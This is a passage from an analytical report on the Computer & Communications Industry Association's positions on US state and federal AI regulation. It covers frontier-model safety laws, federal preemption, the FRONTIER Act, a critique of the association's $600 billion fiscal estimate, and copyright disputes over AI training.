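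The cost objection is stronger, because an audit's value depends on the standard it applies. Schruers raised this at the December panel when he asked what an AI audit would measure. Without agreed tests for dangerous capabilities, auditors may only check paperwork, and companies would pay for audits that provide little assurance. Illinois may provide the first real evidence of whether this happens.

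CCIA released its report on the year's state laws on 1 December 2026, the day of that panel. The association's announcement, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), lists its current objections as overly broad definitions, complex compliance requirements and expansive liability. It mentions the Illinois audits without arguing against them directly. Megan Stokes, CCIA's state policy director, called for "targeted, practical safeguards that hold appropriate actors accountable for harmful conduct", a gentler version of the association's main complaint about SB 1047. The larger change is that inconsistency between states is now a central argument. It was secondary in the case against SB 1047, when there was little state AI law.

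### Do the state laws conflict?

Suppose that at noon on 1 March a developer discovers a serious safety incident that it must report under both California's and New York's laws. New York's 72-hour deadline falls at noon on 4 March, and California's 15-day deadline falls on 16 March. A company that reports to both states by noon on 4 March meets both deadlines. If people are in imminent danger, California requires the company to alert an authority within 24 hours, by noon on 2 March. Illinois also requires incident reports, but its deadline can't create a conflict either, because a company can always meet the shortest of the three.

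A developer that hires an auditor to comply with Illinois law can also report the audit in its California and New York disclosures, and none of the three states' laws forbids anything another requires.

The duplication still burdens companies, because each state has its own agency to notify and its own definition of an incident. Lawyers have to analyse the same event several times, perhaps during an emergency. A company might also have to explain why it reported an event in one state but not in another, where the event doesn't count as an incident. These burdens are modest for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

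CCIA could make a better argument than that state laws conflict. A company that trains one model for the whole country will usually follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, so Illinois has in effect decided for the whole country that the largest developers need audits, and voters in the other 49 states had no say. Whether that is a problem depends partly on what one thinks of audits. This argument also objects to one state having too much influence, which is almost the opposite of objecting to a patchwork of different state rules.

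The frontier laws have also been growing more alike. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills, and found that all of them impose the same four duties: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains SB 1047's shutdown requirement. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, likewise describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. One reason for the similarity, as CCIA's own *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes, is that legislators "often borrow or mimic ideas" from other states. Each legislature may still add something of its own, as Illinois did.

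SB 53 also allows for a national system. California's emergency office may designate a federal law or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident reporting rules if the federal version is at least as strict.

The patchwork claim is more persuasive outside frontier safety. States are writing separate rules on chatbots, children, labels and hiring, and these affect many more companies, including small ones. In New York alone, CCIA's *Veto Request on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026) asked Hochul in July to veto a bill on chatbot features for minors, and its *Veto Request on NY A3411* (2026) asked her in August to veto one requiring warnings on generative AI systems. In the second letter, CCIA objected to unclear definitions, as Sepe had in Connecticut. Showing different notices to users in different states is harder for a chatbot company than filing an incident report early is for a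 frontier laboratory.

### Europe's single rulebook

The European Union's AI Act is a test of how much CCIA values uniformity for its own sake. It is one law for 27 countries, so it largely provides the single rulebook that CCIA wants in America, but it is also stricter. CSIS found that it covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current US state law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and regulators can designate smaller models too. That power partly meets CCIA's objection to SB 53 about small developers.

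In June 2025, weeks before the EU's AI Act began to impose duties on general-purpose models, CCIA's Brussels office asked EU leaders to pause the Act because important guidance was still missing. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July to help developers comply, but the office complained that it still placed a disproportionate burden on them. Among CCIA's members, Amazon and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. That November, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, a step toward the pause the office had requested.

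The call for a pause was partly about timing, as a company can reasonably want to see the guidance before it has to comply, while the complaint about the code was about its content. Neither was an objection to having one set of rules for the continent. In Washington, Downey and Sepe cited the code as an example of leniency when arguing against New York audits, noting that it let developers choose internal assessments.

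CCIA therefore seems to want rules that are both uniform and light, and those aims are compatible. But it often argues against state laws as if its only objection were that they differ from one another. A federal law with mandatory audits and broad developer liability would end the patchwork of state laws, but CCIA's record in Brussels suggests it would oppose that law too.

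## What does CCIA want from the federal government instead?

CCIA wants Congress to override state AI laws and wants federal policy to rely mainly on existing law and technical standards. It has said much less about what a federal AI law should require of developers. This matters because the leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would make large developers pay for outside audits, a requirement CCIA opposed in New York. One of the bill's two lead sponsors now also wants it to leave stricter state laws in force.

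### From voluntary commitments to a national framework

CCIA set out its general approach in a June 2023 white paper, *Understanding AI*, which argues that legislators should apply existing law first, including discrimination and product liability law, and write new rules only for problems specific to AI. The rules should be stricter where the stakes are higher, so a medical diagnosis system would need human supervision and a video game might need none. Existing agencies would enforce them rather than a new department, perhaps with NIST coordinating.

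The paper also says that liability for harm caused by AI should fall on "the actor most capable of minimizing harm". Cloud providers would generally not be responsible for what a model produces, but developers could be liable for defects in its design. CCIA gives the easy example of a developer who intentionally builds a model that ranks people of colour as less creditworthy. SB 1047 raised the harder case of a developer who carelessly releases a model that criminals can use to build weapons. Under CCIA's principle, the developer could be liable there too, since only the developer can add safeguards before release.

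In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Amazon, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to test the security of their systems before release and to share information about risks, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group. EPIC's deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, said in a 2023 EPIC statement that voluntary commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech" and called for enforceable rules.

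President Biden signed an executive order on AI that October. CCIA quoted two staff members in a press release that mentioned the order the same day. Landau called for a "risk-based approach" and Sternburg defended existing copyright law, but neither said whether they supported the order.

The order gave NIST the job of writing safety guidance, and in February 2024 Landau sent the agency detailed comments for CCIA (2024). He supported NIST's Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and managing AI risks, and said that many members already used it. He suggested that NIST draw methods from the members' own safety principles, including those agreed with the White House. He also recommended *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system or try to make it misbehave, before and after release. He thought small companies could afford this too, and wrote that "an entity should never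 build an AI system it is incapable of red-teaming". He admitted that members lacked the knowledge to test whether a model would give out information on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that good benchmarks for generative AI did not yet exist.

That is a surprisingly demanding position for an association that signed a letter against SB 1047 the following month. Landau was commenting on voluntary guidance, and he warned NIST not to reduce red-teaming to a checklist. But if no company should build a system it can't test, it is hard to object in principle to a law against doing so. CCIA could then object only to who sets the tests, how good they are, and what happens to a company that skips them.

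Donald Trump's second administration quickly rolled back Biden's order and asked the public for ideas for an action plan, according to IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*. In March 2025 CCIA (2025) asked for a unified national approach, better infrastructure, balanced export controls, support for fair use and protection for open-source development. Under the AI Action Plan, released on 23 July, the federal government was to limit overly restrictive state and federal AI rules. Landau welcomed the plan in a CCIA (2025) statement, praising its support for data centres, exports and open-source models, and its instruction that agencies create frameworks for AI security.

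Schruers himself commented on 20 March 2026, when the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". In his statement for CCIA, he asked Congress to work closely with industry experts and warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge". He did not mention state law or say what a national standard should contain.

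Landau had been much clearer in an October 2025 filing with the White House science office, *Comments of Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2025). He asked for a federal law "at least partially preempting state AI regulation" and said it should stop states from acting at all wherever it applied. He wrote that setting federal minimum standards while letting states go further would lead to the "regulatory morass" that preemption is supposed to prevent.

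In the same filing, Landau admitted that CCIA had "not identified specific regulations that are already in effect" that harmed AI development. He also complained about the cost of a growing patchwork of state laws and about new privacy rules in California, but he presented most of the harm he expected from the states as a future problem.

### Attempts to override state law

The first attempt at preemption was the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that encouraged Schruers in May 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to strip it from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast. That November, Congress considered attaching preemption to the annual defence bill. Wagener published an estimate supporting the idea, but Congress did not adopt the measure.

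President Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December that *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) describes as aimed at preempting state regulation. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, made this point within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

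CCIA's view of the order is unclear. Landau's October filing had urged the administration to work with Congress, which suggests the association preferred a statute. The order's effect so far is also hard to judge. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, but in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a milder law based on notices.

The FRONTIER Act is more ambitious because it pairs preemption with federal duties. It grew out of a June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios'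 *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The sponsors narrowed it and introduced the bill on 23 July.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years must publish and follow a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit.
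- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending must also retain a government-licensed verifier, which can see its unredacted records at any time.

Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a single breach lasting 30 days could cost $30 million, compared with at most $1 million under California's SB 53. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. These rules would burden CCIA's largest members more than any of the state frontier laws they were meant to replace.

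In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets. The bill would have left in place state laws that protect minors, apply to businesses generally, or regulate the companies and people who use AI. It would therefore have replaced the state laws that already resemble one another and kept many of the rules on chatbots and hiring that give companies more trouble.

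On 19 November Trahan released a new summary that turned the clause into a floor, so state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. It is unclear whether a state law with a shorter reporting deadline but smaller fines would count as more protective. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

It is unclear whether CCIA supports the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the bill in July, and CCIA was not among them. The November version fails the test in Landau's filing because it sets a federal minimum without preventing states from imposing stricter rules. CCIA's chances of getting a federal limit on state rules also look worse than they did in the summer, because Democrats take control of the House in January.

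### Would preemption save $600 billion?

CCIA's economic case rests on Wagener's estimate that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) attributes about $39 billion of this to cheaper government contracts and $561 billion to extra tax revenue.

To estimate the savings on contracts, Wagener starts with the $126 billion a year that the government spends on professional services, or about $1.3 trillion over a decade. CCIA's own research found that workers who use AI tools report being 15 per cent more productive. Wagener assumes that preemption would raise adoption by 20 per cent, multiplies the two percentages to get a 3 per cent productivity gain, and takes 3 per cent off the $1.3 trillion.

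That multiplication works only if another 20 workers in every hundred start using AI. A 20 per cent increase in the number of users would usually add far fewer. CCIA says that about two in five American adults already use generative AI at work. If contractors' staff were similar, a 20 per cent increase would raise the number of users from 40 in every hundred to 48. Productivity would rise by 1.2 per cent, and the saving would be about $16 billion. Wagener gives no evidence for the 20 per cent under either reading, and he also assumes that competition would make contractors pass on the whole saving.

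The tax estimate is much larger and has a more serious problem. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that AI would make the economy 1.5 per cent larger by 2035. That is $659 billion in 2035, based on a projected GDP of about $44 trillion. Wagener assumes the gain grows from $47 billion in 2026, which gives about $3.24 trillion over ten years. Federal revenue has averaged 17.3 per cent of GDP, and that share of $3.24 trillion is $561 billion.

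But Penn Wharton's 1.5 per cent is its estimate of what AI will add to the economy, and Wagener credits all of it to preemption. His table compares GDP "with federal preemption" to a baseline that includes none of this gain. That would be correct only if, without preemption, state laws would eliminate AI's entire contribution to growth for ten years. Wagener doesn't claim this in the text, where he says that "most" of the benefits would probably arrive after 2035 without preemption.

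A better calculation would multiply the $561 billion by the share of the gain that state laws would prevent. If they prevented 10 per cent, preemption would raise about $56 billion over the decade, less than a tenth of one per cent of projected federal revenue. At 50 per cent, it would raise about $280 billion. The 10 per cent is only an illustration, but the result depends almost entirely on this share, which Wagener never estimates. He also leaves out the cost of whatever federal rules replaced the state ones, and any harm the state laws would have prevented.

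His earlier estimate, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), was $269 billion. He published it that May, when the moratorium was before Congress.

| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain for AI users | 25% | 15% |
| Saving on contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra GDP over ten years | $1.2 trillion | $3.24 trillion |
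| Extra tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

The total more than doubled in six months because Wagener changed his method, not because he had learned anything new about the effect of state laws. In May he took a Goldman Sachs projection that AI would raise annual growth by 0.4 percentage points, or about $120 billion a year, and multiplied by ten. But growth accumulates, so the economy would be about $120 billion larger in the first year, $240 billion larger in the second, and so on. His November estimate included this accumulation. The new method was sounder, but both estimates credit preemption with the whole benefit of AI.

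Wagener reports that states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. His source is a list that the National Conference of State Legislatures updated on 10 July, so the count leaves out SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which governors signed later that year. Texas, Utah and North Dakota account for 32 of the 131 laws, and California for three. Wagener gives only state totals, so his table doesn't show how many of the laws put duties on private companies and how many deal with, say, a state agency's own use of AI. Landau had put the number passed at nearly 200 in a filing a month earlier. Neither number is good evidence of how far the laws conflict.

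### The December 2026 panel

Schruers argued for a national standard on 1 December 2026, at a Washington conference on broadband and AI. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said, according to Keith's report. He cared whether the country had "a harmonized national approach". This position is more moderate than the one he took when he welcomed the 2025 moratorium, which would have created no national standard.

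Schruers's example of conflicting laws came from online safety. Some laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict collecting or storing the personal information needed to do so. This conflict is a real difficulty and a better example than anything in the frontier AI laws. He also argued that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses, and that some services might pull out of states where compliance is too difficult. This argument also supports preempting chatbot or privacy laws more than frontier AI laws.

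Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, replied that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted, and that states could test different approaches for Congress to learn from. He was willing to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but wanted states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. That division is close to the one in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, but Fiefia criticised the bill for overriding state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit comes from the June draft, and the July summary includes no time limit.

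Butler agreed with Schruers that a federal law could bring consistency, but he wanted Congress to find the strongest protections in state law and match them. Courts could then resolve any remaining direct conflicts. If the federal standard were strong enough, states would have less reason to add to it, and companies might get something close to a single set of rules without Congress barring states from going further. CCIA would probably dislike this approach because it would create consistency by raising requirements nationwide to match the strongest state protections.

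The panel also discussed audits, and Fiefia worried about conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Schruers suggested using standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to define what an audit would measure. CCIA had recommended one of these, ISO/IEC 42001, to NIST in 2024. It covers how an organisation manages AI, so an auditor can use it to check that a company has sensible procedures and follows them, but not to find out whether a particular model could help someone build a weapon.

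The FRONTIER Act partly addresses both men's concerns. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and license the verifiers, and Congress's audit office would report each year on the verifiers' independence. But the verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which no ISO standard can determine.

### Copyright

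Copyright is already federal law, and CCIA wants Washington to leave it unchanged. It holds that training a model on protected works is fair use. In his October 2025 filing, Landau argued that licensing could not work because copyright automatically protects almost every email, post and video, many owners are impossible to find, and a model may need billions of works. Even at a tenth of a cent per work, he put the cost at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. That would ruin a startup but would be a small expense for a company that spends $10 billion on AI. His better argument is that administration would use up most of the money before it reached authors.

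Authors and publishers reply that AI companies copy whole works for profit, that the output can compete with the originals, and that some developers already pay for licences.

Courts have not settled whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books in training, though the judge in Meta's case said such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. The combined suits against OpenAI, which CCIA calls the "latest and most important opportunity" to resolve the question, are still pending.
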